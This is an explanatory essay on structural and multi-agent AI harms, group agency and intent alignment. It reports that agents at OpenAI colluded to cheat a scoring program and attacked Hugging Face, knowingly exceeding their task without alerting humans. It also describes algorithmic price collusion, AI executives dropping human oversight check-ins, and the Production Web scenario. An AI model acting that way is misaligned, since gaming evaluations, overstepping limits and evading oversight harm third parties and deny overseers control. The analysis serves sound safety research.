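# Which alignment concepts survive when harm comes from no single agent's goals

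## Harms from accidents, misuse and structure

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Most of its concepts describe one system and the people who build, use or supervise it. The system may pursue something other than what they want, mislead them, or resist correction. Structural harms are different because they arise from interactions among many actors and systems, without any one of them aiming at the harm or malfunctioning. For example, many AI systems can each do roughly what their users want and together produce an outcome that nobody chose. Whether alignment concepts still apply to such harms is a question partly for computer science and partly for economics, safety engineering and the philosophy of groups.

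*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. For example, in 2025 the caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, rose by 55% in a year, and the courts attributed most of the rise to claims written with AI. Some of the letters ran to over 4,000 pages. The paper reports that claimants now contest refusals more often because doing so has become easy, though nothing indicates that they win more often.

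To find out how common flooding is, Schmitz and colleagues scanned government services in twelve countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to produce, demand had visibly changed, and an official or another credible source had blamed AI for the change. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 passed. In 87% of these, people used a language model to produce sophisticated legal text with little effort and did the rest by hand. Most users acted in good faith, but a minority did not, including people in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

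This evidence cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, because the search collected only positive cases and some of the rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Still, US court records also show a rise. TechSpot reports on a working paper in which Anand Shah and Joshua Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. Excluding prisoners, the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Paperwork from these cases in their first 180 days was 158% above its level before AI.

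The strain so far is moderate, and it comes partly from a welcome change: people who once couldn't manage the paperwork can now make their case. But everyone else in the queue waits longer, and the remedies can shut some people out. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests in response to a wave of AI-generated ones, and fees deter poorer applicants most. It is hard to say who did wrong, because the claimants had a right to file, the chatbots wrote what their users asked for, and the courts followed their own rules.

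### The structural perspective

In 2019, people who worried about AI mostly divided its dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption. Accidents meant systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They gave the example of the railways in 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example is meant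 to show only that a technology could do great damage while it works as intended and nobody abuses it.

An analyst of misuse asks what would have happened if a malicious person had had other motives or no access, and an analyst of accidents asks what would have happened if an engineer had been more careful. In both cases, changing one agent would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from situations in which changing any single agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

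They describe how AI and the circumstances around it affect each other. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Existing pressures can also shape AI, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

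The Uber case doesn't fit the avalanche comparison well. A few identifiable people made one decision, and reversing it would probably have saved a life, but the pressure on that team and others like it would have remained. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, deal with such mixed cases by treating structure as a perspective on risks, not a category of them. They define structural causes as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that end in harm. Since any risk can be examined for such causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, and how much changing the incentives would reduce it. They add that anyone who does define a category of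 structural risks should say so and expect its boundaries to be vague.

Others have nonetheless used "structural" for a large category of harm. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable, is structural in the way climate change is. Krueger objected to "accident" because it excuses developers who knowingly risk other people's lives. One reader replied that "structural" excuses them even more, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling a harm structural describes how it came about but leaves open who should have prevented it.

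A further worry is that the word becomes a label for whatever the other headings leave over. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI enters the wider social and technical system, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Little falls outside that. Google DeepMind's safety plan is more exact. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

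- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

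The plan then sets structural risks aside because they are "a much bigger category", each often needs its own remedy, and many call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. This is a reasonable division of labour. But the definition lists only what would not have prevented the harm, so it groups together nuclear instability, monopoly, clogged courts and the slow loss of human influence that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. These problems may have no mechanism or remedy in common.

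The test is still a useful minimum, and the flooded court meets it. Suppose the court decides 50 claims a day and chatbots bring it 5,000 extra ones. Anyone who joins the queue behind them waits 100 working days longer, and if one claimant withdraws, the wait shortens by only about ten minutes. The "one system" part of the test is harder to apply. Correcting a single conversation would barely shorten the wait, but if every claimant used the same model, its developer could end the flood by making it refuse to draft claims. In practice, several companies offer free text generation, so users could go elsewhere. How structural a harm is therefore depends partly on how concentrated the AI market is.

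Real cases can also fall under more than one heading. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years* describes a tenant in New Zealand who used AI to claim $40,000 over unsafe drinking water, a broken dryer and other faults, and won $80. AI-written filings often cite law that does not apply in the country concerned. Better models would spare adjudicators the work of sifting out these errors, but would not reduce the number of filings. The term "structural" means more than "everything else" only if one can identify the interaction that causes the harm, which in the courts is claimants sharing a queue.

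### Agents, incentives and equilibria

A few terms from economics and computer science help describe such interactions. An AI agent is an AI system that acts with some independence towards a goal, for instance by searching the web, filling in forms or sending messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for more autonomous systems and acknowledges that the line is not always clear, while Schmitz and colleagues include ordinary chatbots that can use tools. The wider sense suits structural harms because they do not require much autonomy. A principal is the person or body an agent acts for. A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends towards, whether or not the agent has anything like a desire.

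An incentive is any feature of a situation that makes one action more rewarding than another. Suppose a successful appeal brings €1,000 and one appeal in ten succeeds, so filing is worth €100 on average. If writing the appeal costs €150 in time and trouble, a claimant who weighs only money won't file. If a chatbot cuts that cost to €10, the same claimant will file, though neither the claimant's goals nor the court's rules have changed. Actual people also weigh things like stigma and fatigue, but Schmitz and colleagues note that this simple model often describes whole populations well.

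A situation is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The flooded court is in equilibrium once appeals cost €10. A claimant who doesn't file forgoes €90 on average and shortens the wait by ten minutes for each person behind them. The delay is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision to file. An equilibrium isn't inherently good or bad, and some are useful, such as everyone driving on the left.

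Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its principal wants. Deception means causing false beliefs in others and, on the strict definition, doing so intentionally. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to be corrected, changed or shut down by those entitled to do so. Alignment researchers framed all three concepts for a single system and its overseers. For example, Shah and colleagues illustrate misalignment with one AI system giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that withstand scrutiny by one group of people.

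Hammond and colleagues observe that most AI safety research still has this form, and that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge. They classify failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one of the report's experiments, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for copies without this training.

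The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals when another outcome would leave at least one of them better off and none worse off, so conflict does not require hostility. The report cites a test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. The flooded court fits this definition at least partly. If all claimants sent ten pages instead of thousands, they would presumably get the same judgments sooner. The growing number of claims is harder to classify as conflict, because people who could not file before would be worse off if the number fell again.

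Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues, which the report summarises, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed. The claim that the algorithms had learned to collude is an inference from those margins, though Hammond and colleagues consider it a strong one.

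More capable AI will not solve all of these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. Making agents more cooperative in general would not be enough either, because it would help petrol sellers raise prices as well as help fishers avoid overfishing.

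### Three questions for each concept

Whether a concept made for a single system is of use against such harms depends on three things.

Concepts such as alignment, deception and corrigibility need something to apply to. A claimant's chatbot can be intent-aligned, but it is much less clear that the whole group of claimants, chatbots and clerks can be, since the group may have no goals to align.

**Can one tell whether it holds?** A user can read a draft and judge whether it makes the intended case. In the petrol station example, an investigator sees prices and margins and has to infer from them what the algorithms have learned.

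**Does securing it reduce the harm?** It may be clear what a concept applies to and easy to test for it, yet securing it may make no difference to the outcome. If every chatbot served its claimant more faithfully, the court's queue would be no shorter and might well be longer. Limiting the number of claims per person, one of the remedies Schmitz and colleagues list, would shorten the queue without making any chatbot more or less aligned.

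## When a group of AI agents counts as an agent

A group of AI systems can be intent-aligned, deceptive or corrigible only if the group itself can have a goal, intend to cause a false belief or accept correction. To do so, it would have to be an agent in its own right. If it is, these concepts may apply to it directly; otherwise, researchers have to change them or do without them.

### Conditions for group agency

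People often speak of groups as agents, for instance when they say that a company wants to raise its profits. This could be shorthand for what its managers want. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is sometimes literally true. List relies on an account of agency from a 2011 book by List and Philip Pettit, on which an agent is anything that meets three conditions:

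- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that move it towards some outcomes and away from others, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. Animals and robots can also meet them, and List argues that organised groups such as firms, courts and states can too. A firm's accounts might serve as its beliefs, and its business plan as its goals. A group needs to meet more than these three conditions to be conscious or morally responsible.

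List takes group agency literally because social scientists need it to explain behaviour. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a single actor that maximises profit, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. If the best explanation of something's behaviour has to ascribe goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has those goals, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because their best explanations require it.

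The same argument excludes many groups. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street explains nothing. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List holds that the agents are the individual workers. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as observers need to ascribe goals to the whole.

### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

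If a group's views always matched those of most of its members, it would be easy to dismiss talk of group agents as shorthand. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows that they need not match. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. The judges vote as follows:

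| Judge | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court counts votes on liability itself, the defendant wins two to one. If it counts votes on the two premises and then applies the law, each premise passes two to one and the defendant is liable, although most judges think otherwise. This happens because a different majority supports each premise, and only judge C is in both majorities.

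A group can even approve something that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a chairperson who held a separate vote on each would announce that the group had approved the sacrifice.

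Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, as the court would if it affirmed both premises and denied what follows from them. Or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule most of its members. Avoiding votes on reasons only helps for a while, because a group's past decisions will eventually commit it to an answer on some new question. List and Pettit proved that no procedure meeting certain modest requirements can always turn the members' judgements on connected issues into one rational set.

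In Pettit's view, a group that chooses consistency has a mind of its own, though not a collective consciousness. The court's verdict does follow mechanically from its members' votes on the premises, but an observer who knew only what each judge thought about liability would predict the wrong verdict. Overseers of AI systems could make the same mistake. If three AI reviewers vote separately on whether a program works and whether it is secure, they can release a program that two of them would have held back.

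### A causal test

A court has rules for reaching a view, but a collection of AI systems may have none, so recognising an agent in it requires another method. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent when an observer can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational choices of a single agent with goals. The predictions must also hold when somebody interferes, for example by changing what the members want. The researchers are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form one agent with abilities and goals that none of them has, a possibility related to what others call patchwork AGI.

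Formally, the test compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, including how each one makes its choices and what it gains from them. The simple model has a single decision-maker in place of the group. Two translation rules connect the models: τ turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω turns an intervention *y* on the members into an intervention ω(*y*) on the single decision-maker. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

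P(τ(V) after *y*) = P(W after ω(*y*)),

where V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model, W for those in the simple one, and P for their probability distribution. In words, one can intervene on the members and then summarise what happens, or intervene on the imagined single agent, and the results will agree.

The single decision-maker must also behave rationally. In the main version of the test, this means it adopts the policy with the highest expected utility, however the rest of the model works. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. If every outcome has the same utility, anything passes, because all actions are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if changes elsewhere in the model can change how it behaves. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, members that never adjust their policies to the rest of the system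 cannot form a non-trivial agent.

One of their examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a common design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a version with a single decision, the pair is still equivalent to one agent that maximises the reward.

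This matters for safety because an existing method for finding incentives, applied to the detailed model, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings. The pair does have one, since changing the surroundings can raise the reward. An auditor who checked the actor and the critic separately would miss this incentive.

The same approach can measure how closely a group resembles an agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country used the median vote, these predictions had 89% less error than assuming that nothing would change. They had 95% less error under a voting system that charges people for the effect of their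 votes on others. When one random citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than assuming no change.

How closely a population resembles an agent can therefore depend on its voting rule as well as its people. But the simulation was deliberately simple, and failing to find a good one-agent model does not prove that none exists.

### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

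Group behaviour can also persist largely regardless of who is in the group. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for such cases in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers can change places, with whoever is in front choosing the path and the others following. Someone who wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that walker alone.

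Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, which corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In an economy, competition can act as this loop. A company that refuses to automate loses business to companies that automate, so automation goes ahead regardless of which company moves first or whether it replaces managers or engineers first. In the Production Web, a story that Critch tells in several versions, this pressure leads to human extinction. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not prevent that, because other companies would take over its role. The flooded court is similar on a small scale, because claimants can switch to another chatbot if one is aligned or shut down.

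Critch does not regard all such processes as bad, and endorses one that could protect society, a proposed market in ways of regulating AI risks. Critch also sees the agent-focused and agent-agnostic descriptions as complementary, like chemistry and biology, because each suggests a different remedy. The first suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

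Critch declines to call the processes themselves agents, arguing that this would confuse more than help. The concept is meant to draw attention to control loops other than the people, companies and machines usually considered. For readers who still want to treat the processes as agents, Critch offers an informal definition: a process that runs on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them.

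That definition is probably too generous. A traffic jam seems to satisfy it, since the jam persists while cars leave at the front and join at the back. But if the police open another lane, the jam does not start blocking traffic in some other way. The walkers will take a different street to the restaurant if their usual one is closed. A robust process only has to survive interference, whereas an agent also changes its methods to reach the same result. The causal test can detect this difference, because a model of one agent with a destination would predict the detour. List might still say that the only agents on the street are the individual walkers, whose own intentions explain the detour just as well.

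### A team and a market

Suppose a user asks a team of AI agents to build a booking website. One agent plans the work, several write code and one tests it, and all consult a shared list of what is finished and what is broken. The list serves as the team's beliefs, and the user's specification serves as its goal. To apply the causal test, one could shut down a coder or change the specification halfway through. If the planner reassigns the work and the team meets the current specification, it behaves as a single agent would.

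Such a team is a bearer, so one can ask whether it is trying to do what the user wants, and the answer may differ from the answer for each member. For example, the coders may aim only to pass the tests, and the tester only to write tests that run without errors. The team as a whole may then work towards a website that passes easy tests. But if the user had divided up the work and no agent could react to what the others did, the only agents would be the user and the individual members.

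A market is harder to classify. Jørgensen and colleagues mention buyers and sellers as a group that one might see as a collective agent even though its members have different objectives. Imagine a market with many small sellers, where buyers will take *n* units at a price of 100 − *n*, and the *n*th unit costs *n* to produce. Competition leads to sales of 50 units, where the price equals the cost of the last unit. A single agent maximising the total gains from trade would also choose 50. If the government taxes each sale by 20, sales fall to 40, and the imaginary agent would choose 40 too if it treated the tax as a cost, so the market passes the causal test so far.

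Suppose the sellers merge. The new firm earns the most profit by selling only about 33 units. Buyers' tastes and production costs have not changed, so an agent that wanted to maximise the gains from trade would still choose 50. The one-agent model predicts the effect of the tax but not of the merger. Whether the market resembles an agent therefore depends on which interventions one considers, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave that choice to the context.

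The answer is clearer under List's standard. An ordinary market is not an agent, because the decisions of the buyers and sellers explain all of these numbers without the imaginary agent. Prices carry information, somewhat as beliefs do, but the buyers and sellers use them for their own purposes rather than for any purpose of the market. Intent alignment and corrigibility therefore don't apply to an ordinary market, although they can apply to the firms in it. Critch's term describes the market better, with competition as the control loop.

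### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how this happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to leave messages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

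Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way and were looking for a way to deceive the program that would score them. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several motives, and the scoring program was the main one for about 60. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

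The agents on the board met List's three conditions to a surprising degree. They shared a belief that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief shaped much of what they did for days. They shared the goal of finding a way to cheat that would work for everyone. They also had ways of acting together. They assigned tasks to one another, claimed parts of the work, and called for pauses or vetoes. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation.

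The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." When the attack began to look promising, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours quickly joined it.

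There are also reasons to doubt that all 1,200 formed one agent. Coordination sometimes failed. For example, one agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Copies of the same model in the same situation would also tend to have the same goals without forming a group. The sacrifices are better evidence of a group, because an agent concerned only with its own score would not have made them. But some of the agents that volunteered expected to fail anyway, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. METR also warns that the AI systems it used for analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

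Researchers could help decide the matter by telling one agent that the scoring program reads no records, then seeing whether the correction spreads and changes what the others do. A group with shared beliefs should change course, while a crowd of similar agents would carry on unless each one learned the truth separately.

Events before and during the attack provided some evidence about the process. On 6 July OpenAI erased an earlier message board that other agents had used. New agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon some had created another board. A few hours later, an agent unaware of it founded the board that most agents came to use. So the practice of forming boards returned with different agents, as one would expect from Critch's concept.

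The attack itself was less robust. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, and activity fell sharply. The agents that stopped included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Their loss may not fully explain the drop, because the agents had found little by then that helped them with the scoring program.

Misalignment can plausibly be attributed to the smaller working groups, which had owners, plans and members that mostly respected vetoes. The board as a whole is a borderline case, but we don't need to settle it, because the individual agents were clearly misaligned. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, one of them giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found none that alerted a human. The harm therefore counts as misalignment rather than structural harm on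 Google DeepMind's definitions. Stopping one ordinary participant would probably have changed little, but correcting the model that most of them shared could have prevented the attack.

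## Intent alignment when every AI serves its own principal

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task, so investigators could call those agents individually misaligned. But a group of AI systems might also cause harm while each served its own principal. Whether better alignment could prevent such harm depends partly on what counts as alignment for a single system.

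### Christiano's definition

The definition of intent alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H, the principal, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave nearly the same definition and called the property intent alignment.

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. These are failures of knowledge or ability, and correcting them would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

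Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts it as aligned because it is trying to get what H wants and is only wrong about what that is. This is the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the AI is misaligned because it isn't aiming at oranges, the thing H actually wants. Christiano considers the *de re* reading defensible but prefers the narrower *de dicto* definition because it separates the most urgent problem from others that probably need different methods. An aligned AI should also try to find out what H wants, for example by asking which fruit to buy if the choice matters enough to H to justify the interruption.

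Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". Developers cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective they trained it on, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them try to have as many children as possible. Saying what H wants is even harder, and Christiano considers it part of the alignment problem.

The definition also covers only one operator. On AXRP, Christiano's example of misalignment was an AI that wants the future to contain many paperclips, while humanity wants people to flourish. Such an AI would fail both its operator and everyone else. But an AI that helps a firm save money by polluting a river can be intent-aligned if the firm wants it to do this, regardless of what the people downstream want.

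### Why harm does not prove misalignment

If alignment depends on motives, a bad outcome alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. Großmann (2026) makes this argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* against people who call an AI misaligned because its actions turned out badly. An aligned system can do harm by accident or through events beyond its control, and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

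This mistake is easy to make because the word "intention" is ambiguous. It can mean a person's explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence they expected or an outcome they would have endorsed. Anyone who chooses among these meanings after the fact can call almost any harm unintended. "Misalignment" would then explain every failure, and nobody could test for it. Großmann recommends deciding beforehand what counts as the intention. Courts do something similar in negligence cases when they ask what a person could have known at the time.

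Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers did severe damage decades later, anyone judging by results would then have to call the same AI misaligned, and it is unclear how long to wait before deciding.

A bad outcome is still a reason to investigate. METR could diagnose misalignment in the Hugging Face case because it had the agents' written reasoning as well as evidence of the damage. An investigator without such records has to ask whether an aligned system in the same position would have acted differently, and sometimes it would have done the same.

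### The ten-firm example

Suppose ten competing firms each have an AI system as chief executive. At each firm, human directors hold regular check-ins to review the AI's decisions, which slows the firm down. A firm that drops the check-ins gains €10 million because it can act faster. But its speed also makes the market less stable, which costs each of the ten firms, including itself, €2 million.

If *m* of the other nine firms have dropped their check-ins, a firm that keeps its own ends up with −2*m*. If it drops them too, it ends up with 10 − 2(*m* + 1), or 8 − 2*m*. Dropping them is therefore better by 8, whatever the others do:

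| Other firms that drop check-ins | Result for a firm that keeps them | Result for a firm that drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 9 | −18 | −10 |

An AI trying to do what its firm wants will therefore recommend dropping the check-ins. If all ten firms drop them, each ends up with −10, whereas each would have had 0 if all had kept them. This is an equilibrium because a firm that alone brought back its check-ins would fall from −10 to −18.

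More generally, let *b* be what a firm gains by dropping check-ins, *c* the harm this does to each firm, and *n* the number of firms. Each firm will drop them if *b* is greater than *c*, and all will be worse off as a result if *b* is less than *nc*. Individual and common interest therefore conflict whenever *b* lies between *c* and *nc*, as it does here, where 2 < 10 < 20.

Each AI system gave its firm the better of the two results open to it, so the ten losses are not evidence that the systems failed their owners. Honesty would not be enough to prevent the losses. An AI could show its firm's directors the whole table and warn them about the losses, and they would still find that dropping the check-ins is better in every row.

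The result also depends on who the principal is. When one firm drops check-ins, it gains 10, but the ten firms together lose 20. An investor who owned an equal share of all ten would lose each time a firm did this, so an AI that served such investors would keep the check-ins. The example assumes that each AI serves its own firm's profits, that the firms cannot make binding agreements, and that the gain from speed is fairly large. People who disagree about whether alignment would prevent a catastrophe often disagree about assumptions like these.

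### The Production Web

The best-known version of that disagreement took place in the comments on Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021. Its story of the Production Web illustrates how competition could keep a process going no matter which companies took each step.

The scenario begins with software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make decisions faster, and their competitors fall behind. Soon the highly automated companies trade mainly with one another, in sectors such as materials, construction and precision manufacturing, and need nothing from companies outside their network. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Consumers get an abundance of cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that the companies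 are doing harm. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

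In one of Critch's versions, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand better reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

In the comments, Christiano and Critch both expect competition to make firms automate and reinvest most of what they earn. They also agree that aligned systems will not automatically strike good bargains with one another, and that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny compared with what an automated economy could produce. They disagree about whether the systems in the story are aligned, how much of an advantage a firm gains by neglecting people, and whether researchers should work mainly on alignment or on cooperation.

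### Whether the systems in the story are aligned

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the story describes ordinary misalignment, because the AI systems do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. Critch asked whether Kosoy inferred this from the bad ending or from particular decisions, and asked for an example of a decision that showed that a system was badly misaligned. Großmann drew the same distinction between outcomes and decisions five years later.

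Christiano also thought that the story suggested misalignment, and in turn asked Critch to describe the decisions of an aligned chief executive as its company stopped benefiting people. Such an executive would also automate, trade and invest to earn money for its shareholders, but Christiano could not see where it would start to use that money against them. If water and oxygen were running out, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as other systems work to secure electricity for factories. Christiano also asked why the executive would not explain to its board where things were heading.

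Critch answered that the board would already have told the chief executive not to wait. At first the chief executive and the board meet regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. Then the directors notice that the meetings are making the company uncompetitive and order fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

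This is the ten-firm example with the directors making the choice. People do behave this way. The engineers at Uber who switched off their car's emergency brake were also afraid of looking worse than their competitors. Critch's answer therefore explains why a warning might not be enough. But the directors in the ten-firm example lose only money. The boards in Critch's story eventually die, and a warning of that seems much more likely to change their minds.

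Critch also thinks of alignment as a quantity that can be close to 1 without reaching it, and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks. Critch pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). A system that is nearly aligned in each decision could therefore end up far from what its principal wants. The calculation applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. Critch acknowledged that a nearly aligned system might instead converge on full alignment, but doubted that it would unless it started out very close.

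Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment but still considered the systems in the story very misaligned, because they could serve their principals much better and know this but do not care. In his view, a system that keeps its principal content with each decision while drifting further and further from what the principal really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

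Much of this dispute comes from the ambiguity that Großmann describes. The board explicitly tells the chief executive to go faster, but the outcome the directors would endorse has them alive and in control. Critch calls the chief executive "highly aligned" with the board because it follows the instruction, while Christiano judges it by what the directors really want.

Under Christiano's 2018 definition, whether the chief executive is aligned depends on what it knows. If it foresees that the company will cause its own directors' deaths and keeps quiet, it is misaligned, since anyone trying to do what the directors want would tell them, even if they had cancelled every meeting. If it tries to foresee the consequences and fails, it is aligned but not competent enough. If it warns the directors and they go ahead because their competitors are doing the same, it is aligned and the harm is structural.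 Critch's post gives too little detail about the companies' decisions to show which case applies. Some of it favours Christiano's reading, since Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from their early training.

Another commenter described how honest but incompetent systems could cause a disaster. Two states leave most military decisions to AI systems, which are good at many things but overestimate their skill at deterrence. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and persuade the states' leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. A crisis then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

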